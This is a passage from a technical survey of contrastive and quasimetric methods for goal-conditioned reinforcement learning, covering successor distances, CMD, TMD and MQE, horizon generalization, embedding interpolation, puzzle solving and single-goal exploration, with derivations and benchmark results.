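Myers and colleagues instead compare how likely the agent is to be at the goal if it starts there with how likely it is to be there if it starts at s. Their successor distance is

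d(s,g) = min over policies of log [p(g | g) / p(g | s)],

where p is the discounted state occupancy, counting the present step. If H is the number of steps until the agent first reaches g, then

p(g | s) = E[γᴴ] · p(g | g),

where E is the average over trips and a trip that never arrives counts as zero. This holds because, once the agent reaches g, its future looks the same as if it had started there, except for the discount γᴴ. The successor distance is therefore −log E[γᴴ] under the best policy. Dividing by p(g | g) removes the effect of how long the agent can stay at the goal, so a value for being at the goal becomes a value for first arriving.

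If the trip always takes H steps, the distance is H·log(1/γ), so dividing any successor distance by log(1/γ) converts it to steps. The table shows the converted distances for the four-state example at γ = 0.99.

| Distance | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | Sum of the two | 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamical | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Successor | 70 | 1 | 71 | 5.9 |

State 2 is now far from state 1, because a 50% chance of never arriving costs as much as 69 extra steps.

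The proof that the successor distance is a quasimetric uses first arrivals. Suppose the agent follows the best policy for reaching w, then switches to the best policy for reaching g. The average discount for the whole trip is E[γᴴ] from s to w times E[γᴴ] from w to g. The agent might happen to pass through g before it gets to w, but that can only make it arrive earlier. The best policy for g does at least as well as this combined policy, so

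E[γᴴ] from s to g ≥ (E[γᴴ] from s to w) × (E[γᴴ] from w to g).

Taking −log of both sides turns the product into a sum and reverses the inequality, which gives d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g). The distance is zero only from a state to itself, since reaching any other state takes at least one step, and it is infinite if the agent cannot reach the goal. The proof assumes discrete states.

The successor distance also corrects QRL's mistake with the door that opens on one in ten tries. At γ = 0.99, the distance is 9.6 steps through the door and 5 by the detour, so the agent takes the detour. At γ = 0.5, however, the distance through the door is only 3.5 steps. Heavy discounting can make a small chance of arriving immediately worth more than certain arrival later, so the route with the shortest successor distance isn't always the fastest on average.

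### Reading the distance from contrastive scores

The best contrastive score is log [p(g | s,a)/p(g)]. Subtracting the score for reaching g from s from the score for reaching g from itself cancels p(g) and leaves the successor distance for the policy that collected the data. In the one-way cycle with γ = 0.5, each state's score for itself is log(12/7), so

- d(A,B) = log(12/7) − log(6/7) = log 2,
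- d(A,C) = log(12/7) − log(3/7) = log 4.

These distances are one step and two steps in units of log 2. Because they no longer include p(g), an agent can also use them to find the nearest of several goals, which it can't do with the original scores.

With a learned critic, the subtraction alone does not guarantee the triangle inequality. Even a perfect critic can violate it if the data come from a mixture of policies. For example, if the trajectories are A→B and B→C→A, the contrastive distances from A to B and from B to C are finite, but the distance from A to C is infinite because no trajectory goes from A to C. A network that can only output quasimetrics must assign a finite distance from A to C, which is how the architecture makes stitching possible. The loss still pushes that distance up, so the learned value is not guaranteed to be correct.

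Myers and colleagues call their method contrastive metric distillation (CMD). Its one-step version writes the critic's score as

f(s,a,g) = c(g) − d(s,a,g),

where d is a metric residual network and c is a separate network that receives only the goal. Without c(g), the score could never be positive, because a distance is never negative. In the cycle, c(g) = log(12/7) for every goal and d is 0, log 2 or log 4, which reproduces the contrastive scores exactly. After training, the agent discards c and the actor chooses actions that minimize d.

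The loss applies InfoNCE in both directions, so the critic must also identify the true state-action pair for each future state. Ordinary InfoNCE leaves an arbitrary term in the scores that depends on s and a, and this second task removes it. Because the network compares two inputs of the same kind, one encoder embeds both the state-action pair (s,a) and the goal-action pair (g,a′). Training draws a′ at random, so the network learns to ignore which action the agent takes after reaching the goal.

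The two-step version starts with an ordinary contrastive critic, φ(s,a)·ψ(g), and computes [φ(g,a) − φ(s,a)]·ψ(g) for each pair. It then trains a quasimetric network to match these differences. For a state and a future that followed it, the training limits how far the distance can exceed the difference, and for random pairs, it penalizes distances that are too short. This version is useful when someone has already trained contrastive embeddings.

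### Stitching experiments with CMD

Myers and colleagues tested stitching in a two-dimensional world with four types of recorded trajectory, each travelling in one direction. Some trips required joining pieces from different types of trajectory. The researchers first planned paths by repeatedly moving to the nearby state with the shortest learned distance to the goal. These paths crossed from one type of trajectory to another and followed the recorded directions of travel.

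Myers and colleagues then trained policies offline and tested them on random goals. CMD reached about 80% of the goals, compared with about 50% for the best of the other methods, which included contrastive RL, QRL, Q-learning and imitation. The comparison with contrastive RL is the most informative because both methods start from the same contrastive features, so the difference probably comes from the quasimetric network. They attribute the advantage over QRL to a distance that remains valid under random transitions, but the two methods also have different training objectives. Some of the random goals may not require stitching, so the 80% may not be a success rate on unseen pairs alone.

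On the same ant mazes that Eysenbach and colleagues used in 2022, the success rates were:

| Maze and dataset | CMD, one-step | CMD, two-step | QRL | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 90.3 | 97.0 | 76.8 | 79.8 |
| U-shaped, diverse | 90.3 | 90.5 | 80.1 | 77.6 |
| Medium, play | 78.0 | 72.3 | 76.5 | 72.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 83.0 | 71.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 |
| Large, play | 68.0 | 59.2 | 52.9 | 48.6 |
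| Large, diverse | 74.5 | 63.6 | 51.5 | 54.1 |

The one-step version beat contrastive RL by 13 points on average and QRL by 12, with the largest gains in the large mazes. The two-step version did no better than contrastive RL in the medium mazes and slightly worse than QRL. The contrastive RL scores are identical to those Eysenbach and colleagues reported for five critics, so they probably come from the 2022 paper rather than from new runs with networks of matching size. Myers and colleagues restricted this comparison to small networks and used each method's best result during training.

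### Moving towards optimal distances

CMD's loss fits distances for the policy that collected the data. In the corridor example, the recorded trips that turn off to room Y therefore make room X look farther away than it is for an agent heading there. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced temporal metric distillation (TMD), which adds two constraints to correct this.

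The first constraint is action invariance. TMD measures distances between state-action pairs as well as states, and requires

d(s,(s,a)) = 0 for every action a.

In other words, being in a state is as good as being in that state and having chosen any one of its actions. The triangle inequality then gives

d(s,g) ≤ d(s,(s,a)) + d((s,a),g) = d((s,a),g),

so the distance from a state is at most the distance after its best action. Q-learning takes a maximum over actions to get the same effect. At the end of the corridor, turning towards X leads there quickly, so the distance to X has to be short regardless of how many recorded trips turned towards Y.

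The other constraint makes each distance consistent with the distances one step later:

e^(−d((s,a),g)) = γ × the average of e^(−d(s′,g)) over the next states s′.

This carries the short distance from the end of the corridor back to the entrance. The average for the unreliable door includes the nine tries in ten that fail, so one success in the data does not make the door look open.

Myers and colleagues proved that the data-collecting policy's distances converge to the optimal successor distance when these constraints and the triangle inequality are applied repeatedly. The theorem requires that the data cover every state and action and that the constraints hold exactly. In practice, TMD adds the constraints to the contrastive loss as penalties with a weight of 0.01 or 0.1. In theory, the penalties should dominate by the end of training, but their weight stayed constant in the experiments,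 so the learned distances may still partly reflect the data-collecting policy.

TMD's critic is −d, without the extra term c(g). Its contrastive loss trains the critic to identify which state-action pair in the batch led to a given future state, the goal. Every candidate pair is scored against the same goal, so c(g) would add the same amount to each score and make no difference. The network embeds a state-action pair as φ(s,a) and a goal as ψ(g). It also embeds states with ψ, so d(s,g) compares ψ(s) with ψ(g).

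For the one-step constraint, TMD uses the loss exp(d − d′) − d, where d is the current distance and d′ is the distance from the recorded next state plus log(1/γ). This loss is lowest when e^(−d) equals the average of e^(−d′), as the constraint requires. A squared error on the exponentials has the same minimum, but it gives almost no training signal at long distances, where both exponentials are close to zero. Replacing TMD's loss with the squared error lowered the success rate from 29% to 16% in a maze with random teleports.

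### What TMD gained

Myers and colleagues tested TMD on OGBench, whose "teleport" mazes have random transitions. The table shows success rates, with GCIVL as the ordinary temporal-difference method.

| Task | TMD | CMD | Contrastive | QRL | GCIVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, medium maze, stitch | 69 | 65 | 36 | 18 | 12 |
| Humanoid, large maze, stitch | 23 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ant, large maze, stitch | 37 | 29 | 11 | 18 | 19 |
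| Ant, large maze, navigate | 82 | 84 | 83 | 75 | 16 |
| Point, teleport maze, stitch | 29 | 16 | 4 | 9 | 44 |
| Ant, teleport maze, exploratory data | 50 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 32 |
| Scene with several objects, noisy data | 20 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 26 |

TMD did better than contrastive RL and QRL on all the stitching tasks tested. With navigate data, which already contain long trips, it beat QRL on every dataset and contrastive RL in both humanoid mazes (9% against 1% in the giant one). It had no lead over contrastive RL in the ant mazes with navigate data. Contrastive RL did about as well in the medium and large mazes and beat TMD by 7 points when the ant navigated the giant maze from images.

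The teleport results give mixed support to the theory. The successor distance remains valid when transitions are random, but CMD failed completely in the ant teleport maze, where plain contrastive learning succeeded in 20% of attempts. TMD did best in that maze, but in the point teleport maze it scored 15 points below GCIVL and 2 below simple imitation. Giving a distance the right mathematical properties therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will learn it well.

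In the point teleport maze, TMD's success rate fell from 29% to 19% without the one-step constraint, to 13% without action invariance and to 10% without the contrastive loss. The constraints are meant to improve distances that contrastive learning has already estimated, and they did poorly without it.

### Looking several steps ahead

A one-step constraint passes information back one step at a time, so small errors can accumulate in a maze that takes thousands of steps to cross. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) introduced multistep quasimetric estimation (MQE), which passes information back over multiple steps at a time and drops the contrastive loss.

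For each recorded state and action, MQE picks a waypoint w that lies k steps later in the same trajectory. It then trains the distance so that, on average,

e^(−d((s,a),g)) = γᵏ · e^(−d(w,g)).

In most of the experiments, the waypoint is the next state 20% of the time. Otherwise, k is drawn from a distribution averaging about 20 steps, cut off so that the waypoint never lies beyond the future state sampled from the same trajectory. The loss applies the equation to every goal in the batch, including goals from other trajectories. MQE keeps the quasimetric network and the action-invariance constraint but penalizes small violations more gently.

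A drawback of longer jumps is that if the recorded agent took 20 steps to reach the waypoint, the target includes all 20, even if a shortcut exists. The theorem for MQE is correspondingly weaker than the one for TMD. If there are finitely many states and the data cover every state and action, it guarantees a policy at least as good as the one that collected the data, but not an optimal one.

Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on 19 OGBench datasets, including a new "colossal" maze that can take 4,000 steps to cross. The table shows some of the success rates.

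| Task | MQE | TMD | Contrastive | QRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, stitch | 59 | 9 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 35 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ant, colossal maze, stitch | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 27 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Ant, large maze, exploratory data | 68 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Scene with several objects | 77 | 22 | 19 | 5 | 38 |
| Scene, from images | 38 | 21 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
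| Two cubes, from images, noisy data | 26 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 59 |

MQE had the highest average success rate over all 19 datasets, at 36%, followed by HIQL at 19%. However, MQE lost to HIQL on several image-based object manipulation tasks, and to a goal-conditioned version of IQL on a puzzle with state inputs (19% against 26%). TMD was weak in the point maze, where the body is simple and its movement is predictable. Plain QRL succeeded five times as often as TMD there, and only MQE did better than QRL.

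The longer jumps were essential in the giant humanoid maze, where using only the next state as the waypoint reduced success from 27% to zero. Always jumping 50 steps gave 2%, and sampling the jump length uniformly between 1 and 50 gave 18%. Zheng and colleagues also tried alternatives to the action-invariance penalty, which gave between 8% and 11%.

*Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) warns that MQE makes stronger assumptions about the values than ordinary temporal-difference methods, and that it can perform worse when a quasimetric is a poor fit. Later methods have also outperformed MQE in some mazes. In the giant ant maze with stitch data, ReQRL and LAVL reached roughly twice its success rate, although the figures come from separate papers.

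### Combining tasks on a real robot

Zheng and colleagues also trained MQE on BridgeData, a collection of recordings from a real robot arm. Each recording shows a single task, such as putting one object on a plate, and none combines tasks in the way the tests require. The policy received a camera image and a picture of the desired result, but no instructions about intermediate steps. TRA, one of the methods they compared, is an imitation method that gives its policy a goal embedding trained with a contrastive loss. The table shows the number of successes in 15 trials.

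| Task | MQE | Imitation | Goal-conditioned IQL | TRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object | 12 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Move two objects | 10 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Move three objects | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Move four objects | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a drawer | 12 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Open a drawer and put an object in | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The differences on individual tasks are small given that each task had only 15 trials. Over the four tasks that combined several actions, MQE succeeded in 21 of 60 trials, TRA in 8, goal-conditioned IQL in 4 and imitation in 1. This is evidence of stitching outside simulation, although MQE failed in most trials with three or more objects.

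The robot tests did not include QRL, TMD or contrastive RL, so they can't separate the effect of the quasimetric network from that of the longer jumps. MQE's actor had its own image encoder and took the goal image as input instead of the critic's ψ(g), so the critic's embeddings influenced the robot only through training.

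## Reaching goals farther away than those in training

Joining recorded trajectories can give an agent routes that no single trajectory covers, some of them much longer than any trajectory in the data. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers and colleagues studied when an agent trained only on nearby goals will also reach distant ones. They concluded that this depends on whether the agent would do better if a planner broke the route into stages.

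### Planning invariance

A common way to reach a distant goal is to have a planner pick a waypoint and give the policy that waypoint as its goal. A policy is planning-invariant if this makes no difference to its actions:

π(a | s,g) = π(a | s,w), where w is the waypoint the planner picks for the trip from s to g.

For example, an agent at one end of a corridor should take the same first step whether its goal is the door at the other end or the room behind it. The planner that Myers and colleagues use picks the waypoint w with the lowest d(s,w) + d(w,g). If d is a quasimetric, this lowest sum equals d(s,g), so going through w adds no distance. The lowest sum can't be less than d(s,g) because of the triangle inequality, and it can't be more because w could be the goal itself.

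A quasimetric policy takes the action with the lowest d(s,a,g), the distance to the goal after choosing action a. If a is the best action for reaching w, then d(s,a,w) = d(s,w), and the triangle inequality gives

d(s,a,g) ≤ d(s,a,w) + d(w,g) = d(s,w) + d(w,g) = d(s,g).

No action can do better than d(s,g), so a is also a best action for reaching g. But a best action for reaching g may not be a best action for reaching w. If two equally short routes lead to g and w lies on only one of them, starting along the other route is a best action for g but not for w. The theorem is therefore only that some quasimetric policy is planning-invariant, namely one that breaks such ties in favour of the waypoint.

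### From one distance to twice the distance

Suppose a quasimetric policy acts optimally whenever its goal is less than a distance c away, and its current goal is almost 2c away. A waypoint halfway along the shortest route is less than c away, so the policy takes the best action for reaching it. By planning invariance, that action is also best for the final goal. The same argument applies at each later state until the agent arrives. The policy is therefore optimal up to 2c, and repeating the argument extends this to 4c, 8c and eventually every distance.

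Myers and colleagues call this property horizon generalization, meaning that a policy that is optimal for all nearby pairs of states is optimal for all pairs. They extend the proof to random transitions by measuring distances between probability distributions over states. Without planning invariance, horizon generalization is not guaranteed, because a policy could be optimal for goals up to 20 steps away and take a wrong step whenever the goal is 21 steps away.

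The argument only works if the policy is good at reaching nearby goals throughout the state space. A policy that acts at random is perfectly planning-invariant because it ignores its goal, but it often fails to reach even nearby goals. Because of this requirement, the theorem covers distant pairs of familiar states but not unseen goal states, such as those in the untrained fourth room of the 2015 maze.

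The proof also assumes that a waypoint exists between the state and the goal, which the triangle inequality alone doesn't guarantee. For example, if we cap the true distances in an environment at ten steps, the capped distances still form a quasimetric and are exact for nearby goals. But if the goal is 30 steps away, every action appears to leave the agent at the same distance from it, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another.

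In a deterministic environment, the exact successor distance has the necessary waypoints, but a policy that minimizes it is already optimal at every distance. The theorem is therefore useful only for learned distances, where training has to push long distances up towards the limit set by the triangle inequality. QRL's objective does this explicitly, while a contrastive loss does it more loosely by pushing random pairs apart.

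Planning invariance also doesn't require the policy to represent its final goal. Myers and colleagues describe a planning-invariant policy as mapping trips of n, 2n and 4n steps to similar internal representations. In their proof, this representation is the action, so the policy could take the same action for a distant goal as for the next waypoint.

### When each doubling loses some success

Learned policies make mistakes, so Myers and colleagues also consider a policy that always succeeds up to some distance and whose success rate is then multiplied by η each time the distance doubles. They define its reach as the area under the curve of success against distance, with the initial distance as the unit. In the worst case,

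reach = 1 + η + 2η² + 4η³ + …

Each term covers a range of distances twice as wide as the one before. The sum is 1 + η/(1 − 2η) if η is below 1/2, and infinite otherwise. The reach is 1.125 at η = 0.1 and 3 at η = 0.4.

An agent with infinite reach can still fail most of the time. For a goal 32 times as far away as the initial distance (five doublings), the success rate is 3% at η = 0.5 and 33% at η = 0.8.

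Assuming that η stays constant is also optimistic. If a long trip is a series of legs, each with an independent 95% chance of success, the agent completes two legs 90% of the time, four legs 81% of the time, eight legs 66% of the time and sixteen legs 44% of the time. Each doubling squares the success rate, so η falls with distance and the agent's reach is finite. A policy that in effect travels from waypoint to waypoint could well behave like this.

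### How far different critics reach

Myers and colleagues first tested the theory in a small maze, using 3,000 random trajectories of 50 steps. Only 14% of start-goal pairs occurred in the same trajectory. One policy chose actions using the average travel times in the data. Another used the same times, corrected by repeatedly replacing d(s,g) with the smallest d(s,w) + d(w,g) until the triangle inequality held everywhere.

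The corrected version generalized almost perfectly to distant goals, and adding a planner did not improve it. Because the correction closely resembles Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest paths, the theory was very unlikely to fail in this case.

They then trained contrastive critics with 16-entry embeddings in the same maze. CMD, which uses a metric residual network, had an η of about 0.8. Critics that used the Euclidean distance between φ(s,a) and ψ(g) had an η of about 0.5, and a monolithic critic did worse. To measure planning invariance, Myers and colleagues divided each policy's success rate without a planner by its success rate with one. At every step, the planner picked a new random state near the middle of the shortest route.

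Critics with a higher η also tended to be more planning-invariant, as the theory predicts. This evidence is limited because there were only five trained critics, and three of them differed only in their loss. The correlation also doesn't show that planning invariance causes the better generalization, since a critic that estimates long distances accurately would score well on both measures. Planning invariance may also come from sources other than the architecture. Myers and colleagues point to C-Planning, a 2021 method in which agents that explored with a planner later did about as well without it.

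In a harder test, a simulated ant was trained on goals at most 10 metres away and tested on goals up to 30 metres away. The methods included the Euclidean critics, CMD and a monolithic critic trained by temporal-difference learning. None generalized perfectly, and both the architecture and the learning algorithm affected the results.

They also compared CMD with a Euclidean critic in a winding ant maze and on a humanoid, using the same contrastive loss for both. Training goals were again within 10 metres. Each number in the table is η, the success rate at the longer distance divided by the rate at the shorter one.

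| Distances | Ant maze, CMD | Ant maze, Euclidean | Humanoid, CMD | Humanoid, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m and 10 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 m and 30 m | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 25 m and 50 m | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The first row lies within the training range, so it doesn't test generalization. In the second row, the quasimetric critic has a very large advantage in the ant maze but only a small one on the humanoid. In the last row, every η is well below 1/2, which looks more like the series of fallible legs than a constant η. The ratios don't show the success rates, so 0.93 could mean a fall from 90% to 84% or from 10% to 9%.

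Temporal-difference learning should generalize to distant goals with any architecture, given a small enough world and enough data. Myers and colleagues suggest that a better architecture could still help it generalize faster. In an S-shaped maze, they trained two contrastive critics on 10-step trajectories and tested them on goals more than 100 steps away. The critic that generalized better also gave estimates that were more consistent from one step to the next, although neither was trained for consistency. Myers and colleagues did not test whether such a critic speeds up temporal-difference learning. In QRL's online robot tests, temporal-difference learning with quasimetric critics failed on two tasks.

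### Waypoints between two embeddings

A policy that isn't planning-invariant can benefit from waypoints, and under some conditions a contrastive critic's embeddings can supply them with very little computation. *Inference via Interpolation* (Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for the likely embedding of a state on the way from s to g. In the simplest case, this embedding is the midpoint between the embeddings of s and g.

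Their critic has one encoder, ψ, and a learned matrix M that turns a state's embedding into a prediction of its future, so φ(s) = Mψ(s). The score is −½‖Mψ(s) − ψ(g)‖². Because M applies only to the present state, the score from s to g can differ from the score from g to s. For example, in the one-way cycle with γ = 0.5, ψ can place the three states at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 0.89 from the centre, and M can rotate each embedding 30° towards the next state's.

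The derivation makes two assumptions:

- The critic is perfect, so its score equals log [p(g | s)/p(g)] plus a constant.
- Across the data, the embeddings ψ follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with the same variance c in every direction.

Training limits the average squared length of the embeddings, and a Gaussian is the most spread-out distribution with a given average squared length. This makes the Gaussian assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. If there are finitely many states, the assumption can only be approximately true, because the embeddings are a finite set of points.

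The perfect score gives the ratio p(g | s)/p(g), and the Gaussian gives the distribution of embeddings in the data. Multiplying them shows that the embedding of a future state, given s, is also Gaussian, with mean c/(c + 1) · Mψ(s). A good waypoint w has to be a likely future of s and have g as a likely future. Multiplying these two probabilities gives another Gaussian, with mean

Σ · [Mψ(s) + Mᵀψ(g)], where Σ⁻¹ = c/(c + 1) · MᵀM + (c + 1)/c · I.

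Here I is the matrix that leaves vectors unchanged, and Mᵀ is the transpose of M. If M is a rotation, Mᵀ rotates the other way, so the formula combines a prediction forwards from the state with a prediction backwards from the goal. When M = I, the mean is close to the midpoint of ψ(s) and ψ(g) if c is large. If c = 1, it is 0.4 times their sum, 20% closer to zero than the midpoint.

For several waypoints with M = I and a large c, the means are evenly spaced along the straight line between the embeddings. This line can still correspond to a path around a wall, because ψ is a nonlinear function of the state. The paper gives a similar formula for the means with rotations, but it rotates each end only once, and more than one waypoint requires a rotation for every leg.

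"Likely" here describes the behaviour in the data, not the best route, and the waypoint can be any point of the trip, including the start and end. In the cycle, the waypoint between A and C is equally likely to be A, B or C, because each divides the same two steps differently. The formula gives the centre of the triangle, which is the correct average of the three embeddings but doesn't help the agent decide where to go. Interpolation is most useful when the embeddings have straightened the route, so that the average lies on the route.

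Eysenbach and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional maze with a simple controller that steers straight towards its target. The controller could reach nearby goals but usually had difficulty reaching distant ones. They computed a series of waypoint embeddings, found the states with the closest embeddings, and had the controller follow those states in order. The success rate on the most difficult goals rose from 18% to 84%.

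Interpolating between simpler linear features of the states did not produce this gain, nor did interpolating between embeddings from VIP, an earlier method that also learns temporal distances. So the gain depends on how the embeddings are laid out as well as on the information in them. The goals were farther away than those the controller trained on, but not necessarily farther than those the encoders had seen, because the encoders trained on an existing dataset of maze trajectories.

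Interpolation was also tested on recordings of a robot hand opening a door (39 numbers per observation) and using a hammer (46 numbers). Given the first and last observations of a new trajectory, the method inferred states in between with lower error than the same alternatives. This shows that interpolation can reconstruct demonstrations in higher dimensions, but no agent used the inferred states as waypoints to control the robot.

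### Contrastive embeddings for puzzles

In a puzzle with known rules, an agent can try every move and choose the one that leads to the state closest to the goal. Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, tested whether contrastive distances are good enough to choose moves this way. They used a single encoder for states and goals, with the Euclidean distance between embeddings as the critic.

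Ordinary contrastive training failed in Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a maze. Each training trajectory has its own arrangement of walls, so the encoder can distinguish a true future state from a random one by comparing the walls. It did so with nearly 100% accuracy, but the distances between its embeddings had little relation to the number of moves left.

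The CRTR method draws some of the random futures from the same trajectory. The walls are then identical, so the encoder has to use what changes during the game. In practice, a training batch includes two pairs from each trajectory instead of one.

A perfect critic would rank moves the same way with or without this change. If all the random futures shared the same walls, the p(g) in the best score would become the probability of g among states with those walls, which doesn't depend on the move either. The original failure therefore comes from learning. Recognizing walls is easy and already makes the loss so low that training does little to make the encoder learn anything else.

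CRTR also helped with the Rubik's Cube, which has no fixed background. Ziarko and colleagues found that two well-scrambled positions from the same trajectory still share many stickers, and that counting the stickers that differ was enough to classify pairs with 90% accuracy.

Ziarko and colleagues first used the distances to guide best-first search, which keeps a list of positions and always explores the most promising one. CRTR was among the best methods on all five puzzles tested, with the largest gains over ordinary contrastive training in Sokoban and Digit Jumper, a game in which the number in each cell sets the length of the jump. A network that directly predicted the number of remaining moves solved no Rubik's Cubes. The researchers conjecture that CRTR did better because it represents values as distances between embeddings, but the two methods also have different training objectives.

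With no search and a limit of 6,000 moves, CRTR solved nearly every instance of four of the puzzles, including every scrambled cube tested. The cube solutions averaged about 400 moves, while beginners' methods take about 100 and no position needs more than 26. Partly solved blocks appeared along the way, as they do when people solve a cube. Search shortened the solutions, but CRTR solved fewer cubes with it within the same budget.

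Success rates in Sokoban without search were low. Ziarko and colleagues suggest that dead ends are the cause, and the form of the critic may also contribute. An agent can push a box into a corner in one move but can't get it back out, while a Euclidean distance with a single encoder is the same in both directions. This symmetry does no harm in the cube, where the agent can reverse every move.

These puzzles test a different kind of generalization from the ant and humanoid experiments. The cube has about 43 quintillion positions, so nearly every starting position is new to the encoder, but the goal is always the solved cube. That goal is never more than 26 moves away, so the long solutions are not evidence of horizon generalization. Digit Jumper comes closer to testing unseen goal states, because the goal state includes the grid's numbers, which vary between instances. CRTR solved nearly all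 of the Digit Jumper instances too, although new grids presumably resemble the training grids in every other way.

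## Altering the embeddings of an agent with a single goal

Contrastive agents that collect their own data usually practise on goals of varying difficulty, because success on easy goals should prepare them for hard ones. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach instead gave an agent the same hard goal in every episode. Without rewards, demonstrations or easier goals, the agent learned to move, push and pick up objects long before it first reached the goal. A later analysis traced this exploration to the agent's embeddings and tested the explanation by altering them.

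### Exploring with one hard goal

The method is contrastive RL, except that the actor always receives the same goal when it collects data. The critic's training is unchanged, and the actor still trains on many goals from the buffer.

Liu and colleagues initially expected this to work poorly. Until the agent reaches the goal, the critic has no example of it as a true future, so its scores for that goal should be meaningless. The algorithm also doesn't reward the agent for visiting new places.

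In three of the four test tasks, a simulated robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block from one bin to another, or insert a peg into a hole. The fourth was a two-dimensional spiral maze. A policy that acted at random never solved any of them.

| Task | Random episodes without a success | Episodes to first success, single-goal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lid on box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Block to other bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
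| Peg in hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

During training, the robot arm first learned to move to different positions, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up. It also did things with no obvious use, such as flipping the lid over. Liu and colleagues counted how many different positions the object had occupied, and this count grew more slowly once the agent succeeded regularly.

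The single-goal agent succeeded considerably more often on all four tasks than the same algorithm with a human-chosen set of easy, medium and hard goals. Other algorithms did not benefit from a single goal in the same way. Liu and colleagues tried soft actor-critic, a standard temporal-difference method, with a reward only at the goal, with hindsight relabelling, and with a hand-designed reward for getting closer. They also tried RIS, in which a second policy proposes subgoals halfway to the goal. These methods rarely reached the goal, except for RIS in the spiral maze.

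Training the actor only on the agent's single goal, instead of on many goals from the buffer, lowered the success rate. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the agent specializes in that goal.

Replacing the factorized critic with a monolithic one had a larger effect and made single-goal exploration ineffective. The monolithic critic ran out of memory at the usual batch size of 256, so Liu and colleagues used batches of 32 for both critics in this comparison. The result suggests that exploration depends on separate state and goal embeddings, but it doesn't explain how these embeddings produce exploration. Liu and colleagues named this missing explanation as their work's main limitation.

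### Similarity to the goal as a reward

In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) base their proposal on a quantity they call ψ-similarity. This is ψ(s)·ψ(g), the inner product of the state's and goal's embeddings under the goal encoder ψ. They rescale all embeddings to length 1, so ψ-similarity lies between −1 and 1.

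Their derivation assumes that training aligns each state-action embedding with the average embedding of its futures:

φ(s,a) = E[ψ(s_f)],

where the average is over future states s_f drawn from the discounted state occupancy. Taking the inner product of both sides with ψ(g) gives

φ(s,a)·ψ(g) = E[ψ(s_f)·ψ(g)] = (1 − γ) · E[ψ(s₀)·ψ(g) + γψ(s₁)·ψ(g) + γ²ψ(s₂)·ψ(g) + …],

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through, starting at s. The second equality writes out the occupancy as a sum over time steps. Apart from the constant 1 − γ, the right-hand side is the expected return of an agent whose reward at every step is the ψ-similarity of its current state. An actor that maximizes the critic's score therefore maximizes future ψ-similarity.

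For example, suppose one action keeps the agent in a region where ψ-similarity is 0.2. Another keeps it there for one step and then takes it to a region where ψ-similarity is 0.8. At γ = 0.5, the scores are 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, so the actor takes the second action, even if neither region contains the goal. The score for a goal that the agent has never reached is a poor guide to the chance of reaching it, but the actor can still use it to choose between actions.

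The assumption can't hold exactly in most cases. An average of different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1, so φ(s,a) can equal the average only if all its futures have the same embedding. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that this happens when no two trajectories share any states. They also find that when embeddings are spread evenly over all directions, the average future embedding is φ(s,a) multiplied by roughly 1/d, where d is the number of entries in each embedding. The argument still works in that case, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best.

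Contrastive training tends to spread embeddings evenly by the time it converges, but early in training, when the agent explores most, nearly all the embeddings point in the same direction. The proof is therefore weakest for early training, which is the phase it is meant to explain, and the evidence for that phase comes more from the experiments.

(The futures in the derivation are those in the data. This matters less here than for an agent with many goals, whose critic averages over trips to different places. All the single-goal agent's trips had the same goal, although older versions of its policy made some of them.)

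### Why similarity falls and then rises

If ψ-similarity never changed, the agent would go to the most goal-like region it could find and stay there. Bastankhah and colleagues show why contrastive training lowers the ψ-similarity of places the agent has visited without finding the goal.

Suppose the goal is not in the data and ψ(g) stays fixed. Every embedding starts as the same multiple c of ψ(g) plus a random vector of its own. An update with learning rate η changes the embedding of state-action pair i to

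φᵢ + η · [ψᵢ − Σⱼ pᵢⱼψⱼ],

where ψᵢ is the embedding of the pair's true future and pᵢⱼ is the probability the critic gives to pair i as the source of future j. In this symmetric setting, the probabilities pᵢⱼ add up to 1 over j. Each ψ contains c·ψ(g), so the bracket contains c − c = 0 of it. The update leaves the component along ψ(g) alone, because a component that all embeddings share can't help the critic tell true futures from random ones.

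The update pulls the pair's embedding and that of its true future together, which lengthens the part of the vector at right angles to ψ(g). Rescaling the vector to length 1 then shrinks both this part and the component along ψ(g). For example, suppose an embedding has a component of 0.8 along ψ(g) and 0.6 at right angles to it. If an update raises the 0.6 to 0.7, the vector's length becomes 1.06, and rescaling leaves components of 0.75 and 0.66. Repeating this drives the component along ψ(g) to zero, so the visited states' ψ-similarity falls to 0. States the agent hasn't visited keep their high similarity and become more attractive by comparison.

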